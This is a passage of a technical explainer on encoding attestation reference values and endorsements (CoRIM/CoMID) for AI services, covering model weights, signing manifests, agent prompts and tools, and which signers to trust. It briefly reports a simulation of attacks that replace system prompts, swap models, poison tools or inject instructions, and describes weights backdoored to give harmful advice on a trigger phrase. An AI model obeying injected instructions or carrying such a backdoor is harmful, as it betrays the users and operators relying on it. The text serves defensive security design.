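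The developer can avoid this by assigning the number in a conditional endorsement, such as by endorsing weights with a certain digest as security version 2. If the developer later found that this release revealed personal data from its training set, it could publish a corrected release as version 3, and customers could raise the minimum in their policies. Each new release would still need its own digest in a manifest, so a minimum version would lose the main advantage it has for firmware.

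The ordinary version field has the same problem with its source, and the Verifier can only test it for equality. It is useful as a label next to a digest, but it cannot replace the digest.

#### Flags

CoMID has a flag for components that can be updated without a restart. Birkholz and colleagues mainly have firmware in mind, but the definition also covers an inference server that can swap adapters or weights while running. The developer could require this flag to be false. A server that started with the right weights would then match only if its loader also reported that nobody could replace them later. Because the flag describes a capability, this requirement would exclude servers that can change models even if they never do.

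#### Domain membership

A domain membership triple could establish that a complete Example-70B service consists of the weights, the tokenizer and the inference server. The Verifier adds this statement to the claims set only if it finds all three environments. A policy that requires the statement would reject a server that reports its weights but not its tokenizer.

The triple names environments without giving their measurements, so it does not solve the pairing problem. Release 1.0 has the same parts with T2 as with T1. The triple also doesn't exclude additional parts. If the loader reported an adapter as a fourth environment, the other three would still satisfy the condition.

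### Model signing manifests

Some AI developers already publish signed lists of file hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers all the files of a model, which can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is in a separate file, so the developer does not have to repackage the model. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group for open-source software security.

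Sigstore's program stores the list as pairs of file paths and digests, using the format in in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, which defines signed statements about software. To check a model, the program verifies the signature, hashes the local files again and compares the two lists. Any difference counts as a failure. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check Granite models with this program, and tells users to make sure first that nobody has added, removed or modified files in their copy.

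An unlisted adapter in the model's directory would therefore make verification fail in Sigstore's program, whereas the CoRIM algorithm would ignore it. Sigstore's program doesn't detect adapters that the server loads from outside that directory.

The two approaches also serve different purposes. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a supply-chain security framework, distinguishes signed statements about software from remote attestation. An OMS signature lets whoever holds the files check where they came from. The operator of the example service can do this, but the law firm never sees the files, so it needs Evidence of what the server loaded and a reference value to compare with that Evidence.

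#### Converting a signed file list to CoRIM

An OMS file list is quite easy to convert to CoMID. A program could turn each path into a measurement key and convert each digest from hexadecimal text to bytes, with the right algorithm number. It would also have to add the name of the environment, which OMS does not require.

The program has to copy only the files that the loader reports. A signed model directory may also contain a license, a description and perhaps datasets, none of which an inference server loads. One unused `README.md` in the triple would prevent every server from matching. If the OMS list contains shards, the loader has to hash the same shards.

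The signature cannot be carried over to the CoRIM manifest, because it covers the bytes of the original statement. Someone has to sign the manifest, and the Verifier would record that party as the authority for the digests. If the operator did the conversion, the law firm would be relying on the operator again. A model developer could avoid this by producing both the statement and the manifest from the same hashes in its release process.

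Neither the OMS introduction nor the CoRIM draft defines a standard conversion. Model signing is also still developing. Sigstore classifies its program as alpha software, and IBM describes its model signatures as experimental. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add information such as training data sources and the hardware used. A converter would have to treat this information as endorsements, because the loader can't measure it.

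### AI bills of materials

Software bills of materials often include each component's version, supplier and license. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, which began at the security nonprofit OWASP. Both can also describe AI models, including their training data, intended uses and known limitations.

Messous deliberately leaves most of this information out of the proposed EAT profile for agents. An agent can instead refer to an SPDX or CycloneDX document by its address or digest. Messous recommends that the document include the runtime environment, the versions of AI frameworks, important libraries and the model's file format. If the Evidence contains the document's digest, a manifest can list the expected digest. A match shows that the agent refers to the right document, but not that the document accurately describes the agent's software.

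Only part of such a document can be converted to reference values. An entry with a file's hash can become a CoMID measurement if the Attester reports the same file. Many entries give only a name and version, such as "PyTorch 2.3", or the hash of a downloaded package rather than hashes of the installed files that the server loads. A Verifier could compare the name and version with the Attester's report, but this is much weaker than comparing hashes.

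Details of training data, licenses and test results could become endorsements that depend on the digest of the weights. CoMID has no fields for them, so this would require a profile. In the meantime, a CoRIM can use its field for related files to give the address and digest of the bill of materials. People can then read the document and use the digest to check that they have the right version, although a Verifier may ignore it.

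| | CoMID | OMS | SPDX or CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Any files the author chooses | All the signed files | Optional |
| Additional files | Ignored | Cause a failure | No rule |
| Settings of a running server | Yes, if the loader reports them | Only as files | As a description |
| Training data | Needs a profile | Hashes of dataset files | As a description |
| Conversion to CoMID | Not needed | File hashes, but not the signature | Hashes of files that the server loads |

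### Behavior and safety

How much two digests differ has no meaning. The 8-bit version of the example model may give nearly the same answers as the 16-bit version, but nobody can derive one version's digests from the other's without converting the model.

Hashing a model's tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up its layers) separately could remove some of these differences. Sigstore's design allows for this, but the program currently supports only files and shards. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters has 723 tensors, so their digests would take up about 23 kilobytes. The digests would stay the same if someone merged the 30 files into one, because the tensors would not change, but they would change if someone quantized the weights.

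Another solution is to use a conversion program that always produces the same bytes from the same input. The developer can run it and publish the digest of the result, and other people can repeat the conversion to confirm that the 8-bit files came from the 16-bit files. Testing is still needed to determine whether the two versions behave alike.

A digest does not show whether a model is safe. If someone tampered with the training data so that the model gave harmful advice whenever its input contained a certain phrase, the developer could unknowingly publish the digests of the resulting weights as reference values. Every server with those weights would match them.

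A testing laboratory could use a conditional endorsement to tell the law firm that these weights had passed an evaluation. If the results depended on a particular tokenizer or the absence of adapters, the laboratory should add those conditions to the endorsement. Otherwise, the endorsement would also apply to combinations the laboratory had never tested.

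## Writing reference values for agent configuration

An operator can change an agent's behavior without changing the model. The operator could give the example service a system prompt that favors one insurer's contracts, or a tool that emails documents to a third party, and the digests of all 30 weight files would still match their reference values.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) tested checks on agent configuration in a simulation of agents at different organizations. The system compares an agent's model, tools and system-prompt hash with approved values. With the checks off, attacks that replaced the system prompt failed in 27% of trials, because the model itself refused. With the prompt check on, they failed every time. The checks also raised the failure rate from 0% to 100% for attacks that swapped the model, and from 81% to 100% for those that poisoned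 a tool. They had no effect on attacks that hid instructions in the data an agent reads, which failed about half the time either way.

The simulation compared values inside a single program, without signed Evidence. Nguyen and Husain released a package that uses signed reports from the agent's host, but the package cannot detect a false report from a compromised host. The Verifier therefore also has to check the software that reports the configuration, as it does with weight digests.

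### The parts of a configuration

The program around the model, often called the scaffold, assembles each prompt, runs the tools the model requests and returns their results. For the example service, the parts of the configuration might change as follows.

| Part | When it changes | Suitable reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold code and container image | With each software release | Digest |
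| System prompt | Up to several times a day | Digest |
| Tool list and permissions | When the agent gets new tasks or access | Digest |
| Sampling settings | Rarely, or with each request | Range or set |
| Name of a model behind an API | When the provider releases or retires a model | Set of names |
| Retrieved documents and memory | During conversations | Usually none |

Birkholz and colleagues list configuration files, software, firmware and fuses among the things a measurement can cover. The basic CoRIM format has no standard names for prompts or tools, so the operator and the scaffold's developer have to agree on measurement keys for them.

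Reference values work for retrieved documents only if the collection is fixed, as with a library of standard contract clauses. The scaffold can also report whether long-term memory is on, and a profile could represent this setting with CoMID's general true-or-false field.

Several of these parts can share a file. An example from Docker names a model, a gateway that provides a web search tool, and the application in one Compose file, which lists containers and their settings. The file identifies the model as `ai/gemma3` and the gateway as `docker/mcp-gateway`, with no digest for either. Someone could publish different contents under those names without changing the file's hash. To pin the contents, the operator has to include their digests in the file.

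Phala, a company that hosts applications in confidential virtual machines, already measures configuration this way. Its dstack software hashes `app-compose.json`, which includes the Compose file. According to zkSecurity's audit, dstack records this hash in the TDX register RTMR3 before it handles the keys for stored data and encrypted connections. A customer can follow Phala's instructions to fetch the file, hash it and check the result against the attested register.

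### Canonical serialization

Programs can write the same settings as different bytes. The following three JSON texts have the same meaning:

| Text | Length |
|---|---|
| `{"tool":"web_search","max_results":5}` | 37 bytes |
| `{"max_results":5,"tool":"web_search"}` | 37 bytes |
| `{"tool": "web_search", "max_results": 5}` | 40 bytes |

The second text has the keys in a different order, and the third has three extra spaces. SHA-256 gives each text an unrelated digest. If the operator hashed the first and the scaffold hashed the third, the comparison would fail even though the settings were identical.

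A canonical serialization prevents this by allowing only one way to write the data. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020), published as RFC 8785, defines one for JSON. JCS removes whitespace between tokens, sorts keys at every level, and writes each number in a fixed form, so 4.50 becomes 4.5. It would turn all three texts above into the second one.

Partial rules can still cause mismatches. Phala's sample code removes the spaces but sorts only the top-level keys. Tool definitions usually contain nested objects, such as a list of parameters, and a different key order inside those would still change the digest. The code also relies on Python's number format, which writes 1.0 where JCS requires 1. The operator and the scaffold therefore have to use the same published rule, and naming that rule in the measurement key helps.

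JCS also leaves some differences in place:

- **Lists:** JCS keeps the order of a list. If the order of the tools could affect the model's replies, this is useful. Otherwise, the operator and the scaffold can both sort the tools by name first.
- **Text:** Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look alike but have different bytes, and JCS does not convert one to the other. Windows and Linux line endings also remain different.
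- **Large numbers:** JCS stores numbers with about 16 significant digits. A random seed of 9007199254740993 would become 9007199254740992, so two different seeds could have the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

The system prompt is plain text, so it needs only a rule for its character encoding, line endings and final line break.

For the tool list, the digest should cover everything that affects how the agent uses a tool, including its description, parameters, network address and permissions. A digest of only the names would stay the same if the operator changed the database tool's permission from "read" to "write". The digest of the list also doesn't cover the tools' code. In the simulation, Nguyen and Husain identified approved code by its module and function name, so an edited function with the same name would have passed that check. The example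 service should measure local tools as part of the scaffold's container image.

### Encoding the prompt, tools and settings

Suppose the example agent also sends long contracts to a summarizing model at another company, and the operator accepts either of two versions of that model. The operator also wants to keep the local model's temperature between 0 and 0.7. A single reference value record can cover all of this:

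```
/ illustration: configuration of the contract agent /
[
  { 0: { 1: "operator.example",              / vendor /
         2: "Contract agent" } },            / model (product) /
  [
    { 0: "system-prompt",
      1: { 2: [ [ 1, h'2f6a...d813' ] ] } }, / SHA-256 /
    { 0: "tool-list-jcs",
      1: { 2: [ [ 1, h'90be...47c5' ] ] } }, / SHA-256 /
    { 0: "remote-model",
      1: { 18: 566([ "summarizer-2.0",
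                     "summarizer-2.1" ]) } },  / text set /
    { 0: "max-temperature",
      1: { 20: 565([ 0.0, 0.7 ]) } }         / float range /
  ]
]
```

The number 566 marks a set and 565 marks a range. All four elements must match, so a server with the right prompt but an unapproved tool list fails. This single record accepts either model name and any temperature in the range, but only one prompt and one tool list.

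The digests work in the basic format, but the other two elements use general fields, so a profile has to define what they mean. For example, "max-temperature" could mean the default temperature, the temperature of one request, or the highest temperature the server accepts. If it meant the default, a server could match the reference value and then answer a request at a temperature of 1.5. The profile should define it as the highest accepted value, and the scaffold or inference server has to enforce that limit.

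The profile should also specify one floating-point precision. The Verifier compares floating-point numbers by value, regardless of how many bytes they occupy, but 0.7 has no exact binary form, so its stored value depends on the precision. In single precision, it becomes about 0.69999999, slightly less than its double-precision value. If the manifest used the single-precision value as its upper limit and the scaffold reported 0.7 in double precision, the Verifier would reject a correctly configured server. In half precision, 0.7 becomes about 0.7002, which would exceed an upper limit of 0.7 stored in either single or double precision.

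JCS also makes it easy to mix up CoMID's integer and float fields, which never match each other. It writes a temperature of 1.0 as 1, which conversion software could mistake for an integer. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require the conversion rules to specify the field for each number.

### Exact text and patterns

A text entry matches only if it equals the reference value or a member of the set. The basic format has no wildcards, prefixes or patterns. If the provider named its models by date, such as "summarizer-2026-11-20", the operator could not accept every name that starts with "summarizer-" and would have to add each new version to the set. This is inconvenient, but it prevents the operator from approving a model that the provider has not yet released.

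Small differences in spelling matter too. Messous defines the model identifier in the agent profile as a URN, and in one example it begins with "urn:uuid:", but in some of the draft's sample tokens the same identifier begins with only ":uuid:". A Verifier would treat these as two different models.

The agent profile's data retention claim has sample values of "none", "session" and "24h". The law firm could use a text set to accept "none" and "session", but not to accept every period up to a day, because a text comparison would not show that "12h" is shorter than "24h". If the conversion rules turned the period into a whole number of hours, the law firm could use an integer range from 0 to 24.

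A profile could add a new field for patterns, but it would also have to define how to compare them, and each Verifier would need new code.

### Prompts with inserted values

Many system prompts include details that change, such as today's date or the user's name:

```
You review contracts for {user_name}. Today's date is {date}.
```

If the scaffold hashed the finished prompt, which differs for each lawyer and date, 200 lawyers using the agent every day would require 73,000 reference digests a year. The scaffold can instead hash the template, with its placeholders, and report the inserted values separately. One digest then covers every lawyer and date until someone edits the template.

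The operator can still restrict some of the values. A profile could represent the date as an integer, so that December 5, 2026 becomes 20261205, and the manifest could accept a range of dates. If there were only a few users, the manifest could list their names as a text set, but everyone who received the manifest could then read them. In most cases, the scaffold should check the values itself, for example by limiting a name to 60 letters and spaces. Otherwise, someone could enter a "name" that contained instructions for the model.

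Using a template requires more trust in the scaffold than hashing the finished prompt. When the scaffold hashes the finished prompt, the Verifier depends on it to hash the text it sends to the model. With a template, the Verifier also depends on it to put each value in the right place, add nothing else and report the values accurately. The scaffold's code therefore needs a reference value, and outsiders should be able to inspect the code that fills in the template.

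Phala's configuration file can similarly list the names of permitted environment variables, such as `API_KEY`, while their values stay outside the file. An operator can then change a secret key without changing the file's hash. But if the operator put the system prompt in such a variable, they could also replace the prompt without changing the hash.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) takes the division further by having the TEE measure a public wrapper program but not the agent, which remains the developer's secret. The wrapper runs inside the TEE, contains a safety filter and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. For each reply, the signed attestation includes a hash of the user's input and the reply. A customer can verify that the reply went through the filter, but learns nothing about the agent's prompt or tools. This suits a company that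 refuses to disclose its configuration, but a customer who needs to know which tools can read their contracts would still need a measurement of the tool list.

### One prompt change, step by step

Suppose the operator finds that the agent misses termination clauses and replaces prompt A with prompt B.

1. The operator's release software hashes prompt B and creates a reference value record with the new digest. The tool list and settings stay the same.
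2. It puts the record in a new CoMID tag with a new identifier, not in a higher version of the old tag, because this is not a correction.
3. The operator signs a CoRIM that contains the new tag and has a validity period.
4. The operator sends the manifest to the Verifiers, or they fetch it.
5. If a Verifier's policy requires a CoTL, the operator also issues a list that activates the new tag.
6. Once the Verifiers have the manifest, the operator starts servers with prompt B. If the servers started earlier, customers could reject them until the manifest arrived.
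7. The operator stops the servers with prompt A and lets the old reference value expire, or revokes it.

For the same reason, the tag for prompt B should not have a "replaces" link to the tag for prompt A. Under the rules of Birkholz and colleagues, a Verifier must disregard the information in a replaced tag. Servers that still had prompt A would then fail their next appraisal, perhaps in the middle of a customer's work.

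During the overlap, both prompts match, so a customer that needs the correction has to require prompt B's digest in its own policy. If a Verifier lacks the nonce check that Sokolov found missing, the overlap also gives a dishonest operator more time to present an old quote for prompt A, whatever prompt the server is using.

Some scaffolds can load a new prompt without a restart. If such a scaffold records prompts in a TDX register, a server that loaded A and then B has a different register value from one that started with B. The Verifier therefore has to find the latest prompt in the event log, and the scaffold has to record each change before it uses the new prompt.

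### The cost of ten changes a day

If the operator changes the prompt ten times a day and keeps each old prompt valid for 24 hours after replacing it, it issues 3,650 manifests a year and has about 11 valid prompts at any time. At 1 kilobyte per signed manifest, a year's manifests total less than 4 megabytes. That is easy to store, but sending every manifest to 50 Verifiers requires 182,500 deliveries a year. If a person spends ten minutes checking and signing each change, the work takes an hour and 40 minutes a day.

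Phala's documentation shows the same burden in a working system. Any change to `app-compose.json` produces a new hash, which the owner has to register on a blockchain. A single command does this if one person's key controls the application, but not if a group must approve changes or a contract imposes a waiting period. A one-day waiting period would be reasonable for a new tool, but would make frequent changes to prompts very slow.

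#### A delegated key

The operator could keep its main signing key offline and issue a monthly certificate for a second key, which the release software uses to sign manifests. A Verifier can accept these manifests if the second key's certificate leads back to one of its trust anchors. The release software would still sign 3,650 manifests a year, but the operator would use the main key only 12 times.

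Someone who stole the second key could approve harmful prompts, so the Verifier's policy should accept this key only for prompts, not for tools or weights. This is easier if the scaffold reports the prompt as a separate environment. But separating them means that a prompt that is safe only with a particular tool list needs a conditional endorsement for the pair, as weights and tokenizers do.

#### A signed rule

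A manifest can also accept any prompt that carries the right signature. The operator signs each prompt file together with a security version number. The scaffold checks the signature and reports the signer's key identifier, the number and the prompt's digest. The reference value contains only the key identifier and a minimum number:

```
/ illustration: any prompt signed with one key /
{ 0: "system-prompt",
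  1: { 1: 553(12),                           / minimum version /
       13: [ 560(h'b7d0...3e19') ] } }       / signer's key identifier /
```

Birkholz and colleagues name configuration files among the objects whose security versions a manifest can track. They describe field 13 as covering keys that an environment protects, so a profile should state that the field identifies the prompt's signer here. With this rule, a new prompt needs no new manifest. If prompt number 12 proved dangerous, the operator could raise the minimum to 13, which would also exclude every earlier number. To return to an old prompt, the operator would have to sign it again with a new number.

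The rule gives the customer weaker information, because a match shows only that someone with the key approved the prompt, which the customer may never have seen. The digest is still in the Evidence, so the law firm can save it and later ask the operator for the matching text. The scaffold now also checks the signature, and a flaw in that check could let any prompt through.

| | One manifest per change | Delegated key | Signed rule |
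|---|---|---|---|
| New manifests a year | 3,650 | 3,650 | Only when the key or minimum changes |
| Uses of the main key | 3,650 | 12 | Only when the key or minimum changes |
| Prompts that match | Those listed | Those listed | Any prompt with a valid signature and number |
| Who checks the prompt | Verifier | Verifier | Scaffold, then Verifier |
| Withdrawing one prompt | Revoke its manifest | Revoke its manifest | Raise the minimum |

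For the example service, a signed rule would suit minor wording changes to the prompt, but each change to the tool list should have its own manifest. A new tool can give the agent access to more data, and the operator probably adds tools much less often than it edits the prompt.

Another option is to send the approved values with the agent. In Nguyen and Husain's system, the agent's organization writes them into the agent's identity token, and the recipient compares the token with a signed report of what the agent is running. This avoids sending manifests to 50 Verifiers, but each prompt change requires a new token for every agent that uses the prompt.

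### Agents that call a remote model

The entry for the summarizing model covers only the name the agent requests. The provider's servers determine which weights are used, and the provider can assign the same name to a new model without telling the agent's operator. Even perfect Evidence from the agent's machine would not reveal the change.

The provider's service therefore needs its own attestation, with Evidence about its hardware, inference server and weights. The agent also has to verify that it is connected to the attested machine. The provider can include the public key for its encrypted connection in that machine's Evidence, and the agent can reject any connection that uses a different key.

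Even then, the Evidence describes the software and files on the provider's machine. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes this from evidence that a particular model produced a particular output, which a method called SVIP aims to provide. SVIP could help if a provider runs several models on one server, because the attested weights might not be the ones used to generate a given output.

#### Describing the pair in CoMID

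A domain membership triple can record that the contract service consists of the agent and the remote model. A trust dependency triple can record that the agent cannot be fully trusted until the Verifier has appraised the model. This case closely matches one of the situations in which Birkholz and colleagues expect a dependency, where a component runs security-relevant code at another component's request.

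The draft's prose and pseudocode have different requirements for these triples. According to the prose, both parts of a dependency must be members of a domain. The pseudocode instead looks for the model among the members of the agent itself. An author can satisfy both by listing the model twice:

```
/ illustration: triples for the agent and its remote model /
5: [                                         / domain membership /
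  [ { 0: { 1: "operator.example", 2: "Contract service" } },
    [ { 0: { 1: "operator.example", 2: "Contract agent" } },
      { 0: { 1: "provider.example", 2: "Summarizer" } } ] ],
  [ { 0: { 1: "operator.example", 2: "Contract agent" } },
    [ { 0: { 1: "provider.example", 2: "Summarizer" } } ] ]
],
4: [                                         / trust dependency /
  [ { 0: { 1: "operator.example", 2: "Contract agent" } },
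    [ { 0: { 1: "provider.example", 2: "Summarizer" } } ] ]
]
```

The membership statements apply only if the agent and the remote model are in the same claims set, for instance when the agent forwards the provider's Evidence with its own. If the provider keeps its Evidence private and issues only an Attestation Result, the agent can check that result before it sends a contract, but the law firm then has to trust the agent's scaffold to make the check.

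The triples contain no measurements, so the provider must still publish reference values for the "Summarizer" environment, and the Verifier's policy must require Evidence to match them. Birkholz and colleagues also recommend an endorsement for the last component in a dependency chain, which here is the remote model. They add that a component should offer at least as much protection as the one that depends on it. If the agent runs in a TEE and the remote model does not, the policy should reject the pair.

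An agent may also call other agents, which call further models. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the system checked the configuration of the first agent a request reached, but not of later ones. A law firm that wants to know where its contracts go would need Evidence from every service that receives them.

If a provider offers no attestation, the operator can only report the model's name and address. The law firm could then rely on its contract with the provider or refuse agents that use remote models. To refuse such agents, the reference values could require an empty list of remote models, as they can for adapters.

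## Who can act as reference value provider or endorser for an AI service

The example service has parts from several organizations, and a signature on a manifest shows only which of them made a statement. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that, ideally, only the organization that knows a component best supply its reference values and endorsements. They expect manufacturers, distributors and device owners to fill these roles. An AI service adds software projects, model developers and agent builders to that list. The table assumes that the operator of the example service built the agent and rents machines from a cloud company.

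| Part | Best-informed party | Values available today |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and its firmware | Chip maker | Intel: certificates and signed JSON files |
| GPU | GPU maker | Nvidia: signed XML manifests, and CoRIMs in the proposed profile for Azure |
| Virtual machine's firmware | Cloud company | Google: signed measurements in its own format |
| Inference server | Software project | Usually hashes of packages or container images |
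| Weights and tokenizer | Model developer | File hashes, with a signature for some models, such as IBM's Granite |
| Prompt, tools and settings | Agent builder | Phala's customers: a configuration hash on a blockchain |

No model developer appears to publish a CoRIM for its weights. Chip makers are closest to using CoRIM because they already publish reference values for firmware and have drafted CoRIM profiles.

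Only the builder of the virtual machine image, here the operator, can calculate the expected measurements for the inference server. A project such as vLLM knows the hashes of its own packages, but the TEE measures the image, which also contains an operating system. If the operator publishes build instructions that always produce the same bytes, an auditor can repeat the build and sign the measurements independently.

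Apple fills most of these roles itself for Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It builds the servers, writes their software and publishes the software's measurements in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A user's device sends requests only to servers whose measurements are in the log. Apple also releases the software images so that outside researchers can inspect the measured software.

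### When the operator vouches for itself

The company that runs an Attester can also be its Reference Value Provider. Suppose the operator of the example service converts the weights to 8-bit, hashes the new files and signs a manifest that describes them as "Example-70B, 16-bit". Its servers report the same digests, and the Verifier finds a match. The match shows that the servers hold the files the operator listed, but the manifest still misstates the precision of the weights.

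The law firm still gains something from such a match. An intruder who controlled a server but not the operator's signing key could not swap the weights without causing a mismatch. If the operator also had to publish every manifest in a public log, it could not secretly give one customer a different model, because that model's digests would appear in the log too. If the firm later discovered that the description was false, it would have a signed copy of it.

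To learn more than this, the firm needs values from someone else. For an open-weight model, it can download the files from the developer and hash them itself. The firm is then both Verifier Owner and Reference Value Provider, and RFC 9334 allows it to put the values directly in its appraisal policy.

The system prompt is different because the operator wrote it and knows it best. The firm mainly needs to know whether the prompt is acceptable, and a digest can't show that. The firm can ask the operator for the text, read it, hash it and require that digest.

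### Secret weights

A developer that keeps its weights secret can publish their digests, but outsiders cannot compute the digests themselves without the files. They can check that a server loaded the files the developer listed and that these are the same files as last month, but not that the developer listed its best model rather than a cheaper one. The developer often runs the service as well, in which case a match shows only that two statements from the same company are consistent.

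An independent evaluator can help without receiving a copy of the weights. It has to connect its tests to a digest, because testing through an ordinary interface shows how a model behaves but not which files it uses. The evaluator can do this as follows:

1. It connects to a test server whose Evidence includes the weights' digest and the key for the encrypted connection.
2. It checks that Evidence, including the measurement of the software that loaded the weights.
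3. It runs its tests over that connection.
4. It signs an endorsement for weights with that digest.

A customer can then require the same digest from the production servers. The customer has to trust the evaluator's tests and its check of the loading software, but not the developer's description of the model.

### Fine-tuned models

Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, so the digests of all 30 weight files usually change. The original developer has never seen the result and cannot vouch for it. The company that did the fine-tuning now knows the most about the model and has to publish its own reference values.

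A CoMID tag can record both companies. Birkholz and colleagues define three roles for the organizations named in a tag: its author (0), the original maker of the module it describes (1), and a maintainer that changes the module (2). The tag for a fine-tuned model could contain:

```
/ illustration: organizations behind a fine-tuned model /
2: [
  { 0: "Example Models",  2: [ 1 ] },        / original maker /
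  { 0: "Contract Tuning", 2: [ 0, 2 ] }      / tag author, maintainer /
]
```

The draft does not specify whether a fine-tuned model is a changed module or a new one with a new maker. In either case, the Verifier records the claims under the key of whoever signed the manifest and does not check who is named as the maker, so "Contract Tuning" could name any company as the original maker.

The new tag also cannot refer to the original model's tag in a standard way. The draft defines only two kinds of link between CoMID tags, "supplements" and "replaces", and neither fits because the two tags describe different files that are both still valid. The draft allows others, so a profile could define a "derived from" link.

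When a company fine-tunes a developer's model and distributes the new files, an endorsement that depends on the original digests does not apply to them. A safety evaluation should not carry over, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, so the new model needs its own tests. If the company distributes an adapter instead, the developer can still vouch for the original files, and the company vouches for the adapter.

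### An evaluation result as an endorsement

Suppose a testing laboratory gives the contract agent 1,000 tasks on November 20, 2026, and the agent passes 941. The laboratory can publish the result as a conditional endorsement, much as the certifier in the CoRIM draft adds a certificate number to one version of Acme's firmware:

```
/ illustration: test result for one configuration /
10: [ [
  [                                          / conditions /
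    [ { 0: { 1: "models.example", 2: "Example-70B" } },
      [ { 0: "weights-list-v1",
          1: { 2: [ [ 1, h'c41d...90fe' ] ] } },
        { 0: "tokenizer.json",
          1: { 2: [ [ 1, h'77a0...1be8' ] ] } },
        { 0: "adapter-list",
          1: { 2: [ [ 1, h'e3b0c442...7852b855' ] ] } } ] ],
    [ { 0: { 1: "operator.example", 2: "Contract agent" } },
      [ { 0: "system-prompt",
          1: { 2: [ [ 1, h'2f6a...d813' ] ] } },
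        { 0: "tool-list-jcs",
          1: { 2: [ [ 1, h'90be...47c5' ] ] } } ] ]
  ],
  [                                          / endorsement /
    [ { 0: { 1: "operator.example", 2: "Contract agent" } },
      [ { 0: "contract-review-3/tasks",  1: { 17: 1000 } },
        { 0: "contract-review-3/passed", 1: { 17: 941 } },
        { 0: "contract-review-3/date",   1: { 17: 20261120 } } ] ]
  ]
] ]
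```

If the claims set contains all five digests, the Verifier adds the three numbers to it under the laboratory's authority. Each measurement key includes the name of the test, so the policy can distinguish this score from the laboratory's scores on other tests.

The numbers are in the general integer field, so a profile has to define them. It would need to cover at least these items:

| Item | Reason |
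|---|---|
| Name and version of the test | Scores on different versions may not be comparable |
| Meaning of the score | The number could count passes or failures |
| Number of tasks | A small sample gives an imprecise score |
| Test settings | More attempts per task usually raise the score |
| Date | Customers may not accept old results |
| Digest of the full report | Readers can check that they have the right report |

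The margin of error depends heavily on the number of tasks. It is about 1.5 percentage points either way for 941 passes in 1,000 tasks, but about 7 points for 47 passes in 50 tasks, which is almost the same score.

The draft already defines how to compare ranges in the general integer field, which is an advantage over inventing a new field. An insurer could publish its own endorsement for any agent with at least 900 passes.

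#### Changes to the prompt or tools

If the operator replaces the system prompt, the fourth digest no longer matches. The Verifier then doesn't add the score, and the service fails any policy that requires it. This is reasonable because the laboratory tested the model, prompt and tools together. A new prompt could make the agent skip the clauses it used to find, and a new tool could let it send contracts elsewhere.

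If an operator changed its prompt ten times a day and one run of the 1,000 tasks took two hours, the laboratory would need 20 hours of testing a day. The laboratory could also test the model without the operator's prompt and tools, and publish a second endorsement with only the first three conditions. That result would still apply after prompt changes, but it would be less informative about how the agent handles contracts. The law firm could require the general result at all times and the specific one only for its most sensitive work.

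A modified inference server could misreport the weights, so the laboratory can add the server's measurement as another condition, or the Verifier's policy can check that measurement separately.

### Deciding which signer to trust for each component

Birkholz and colleagues leave others to decide how a Verifier gets its trust anchors, and their comparison algorithm does not restrict what an accepted signer may describe. Without a further rule, the operator could use its own key to confirm the weights.

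The Verifier Owner therefore needs a list of accepted signers for each component. This list belongs in the appraisal policy, which in the CoRIM draft determines which parties are credible and under what conditions. The law firm's list might include Nvidia's key for the GPU, the model developer's key for the weights and tokenizer, the operator's key for the prompt, and the laboratory's key for test results.

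The Verifier can apply the list after the comparison, by ignoring entries from the wrong signer. It can also apply the list beforehand, since the CoRIM draft lets Verifiers use their own criteria to select manifests and their contents. Filtering beforehand is safer when endorsements build on each other. Otherwise, if the operator published a false score of 990, the insurer's endorsement could match it before the Verifier ignored it.

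#### Finding the right keys

An administrator can enter chip makers' main keys by hand because there are few chip makers and the keys last for years. Model developers are far more numerous. A Verifier could accept a manifest for the vendor "models.example" only if the signer's certificate belongs to that web domain. This rule would stop one developer from signing for another, but the law firm would still have to decide which domains to trust. The rule is essential if the Verifier uses a public certificate authority as a trust anchor, because otherwise any customer of that authority could sign values for any component.

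Another option is to have someone else supply the keys. *Concise TA Stores (CoTS)* (Wallace, Housley and colleagues, 2026) defines a CoRIM extension that distributes trust anchors for checking reference values and endorsements, among other uses. The sender can attach constraints to a whole set of anchors or to a single one. For instance, an industry association could distribute the keys of 50 model developers. The Verifier would still need a key, installed by other means, to check the association's signature.

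The law firm could also run its own Endorser. RFC 9334 describes this arrangement for owners who want to accept only their own devices. The firm's staff would review each new model and sign an endorsement if they approved it. The policy would then need to require only the firm's approval for the model, though the Verifier would still need the chip makers' keys to authenticate the Evidence.

The CoRIM draft compares authorities byte by byte, so a policy or endorsement has to name a key in the same form the Verifier records. A key's identifier, for example, does not match a digest of the certificate for the same key. In the draft's worked example, the authority is a certificate digest, which would change whenever Acme renewed its certificate. A policy that named the old digest would then no longer match Acme's authority, even if Acme kept the same key. Using a digest of the key itself avoids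 this if the Verifier records authorities in that form.

Anyone who can edit the list of signers can get a false manifest accepted. Birkholz and colleagues treat a Verifier's configuration as a primary security asset and recommend limited privileges, separation of duties and regular audits. At the law firm, for example, one person could propose a new signer and another could approve it.

### Withdrawing a model's values

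Suppose the developer discovers that release 1.0 of Example-70B gives harmful advice whenever a certain phrase appears in a contract. It has several ways to withdraw its support:

| Method | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the manifest | Verifiers discard it | They first have to learn of the revocation |
| Let the manifest or its CoTL expire | The values stop working without any message | The wait can be as long as the validity period |
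| Publish a tag that replaces the old one | Verifiers disregard the old tag | The new tag has to reach them |
| Endorse the digest as flawed | Verifiers add a warning | The policy has to look for it |

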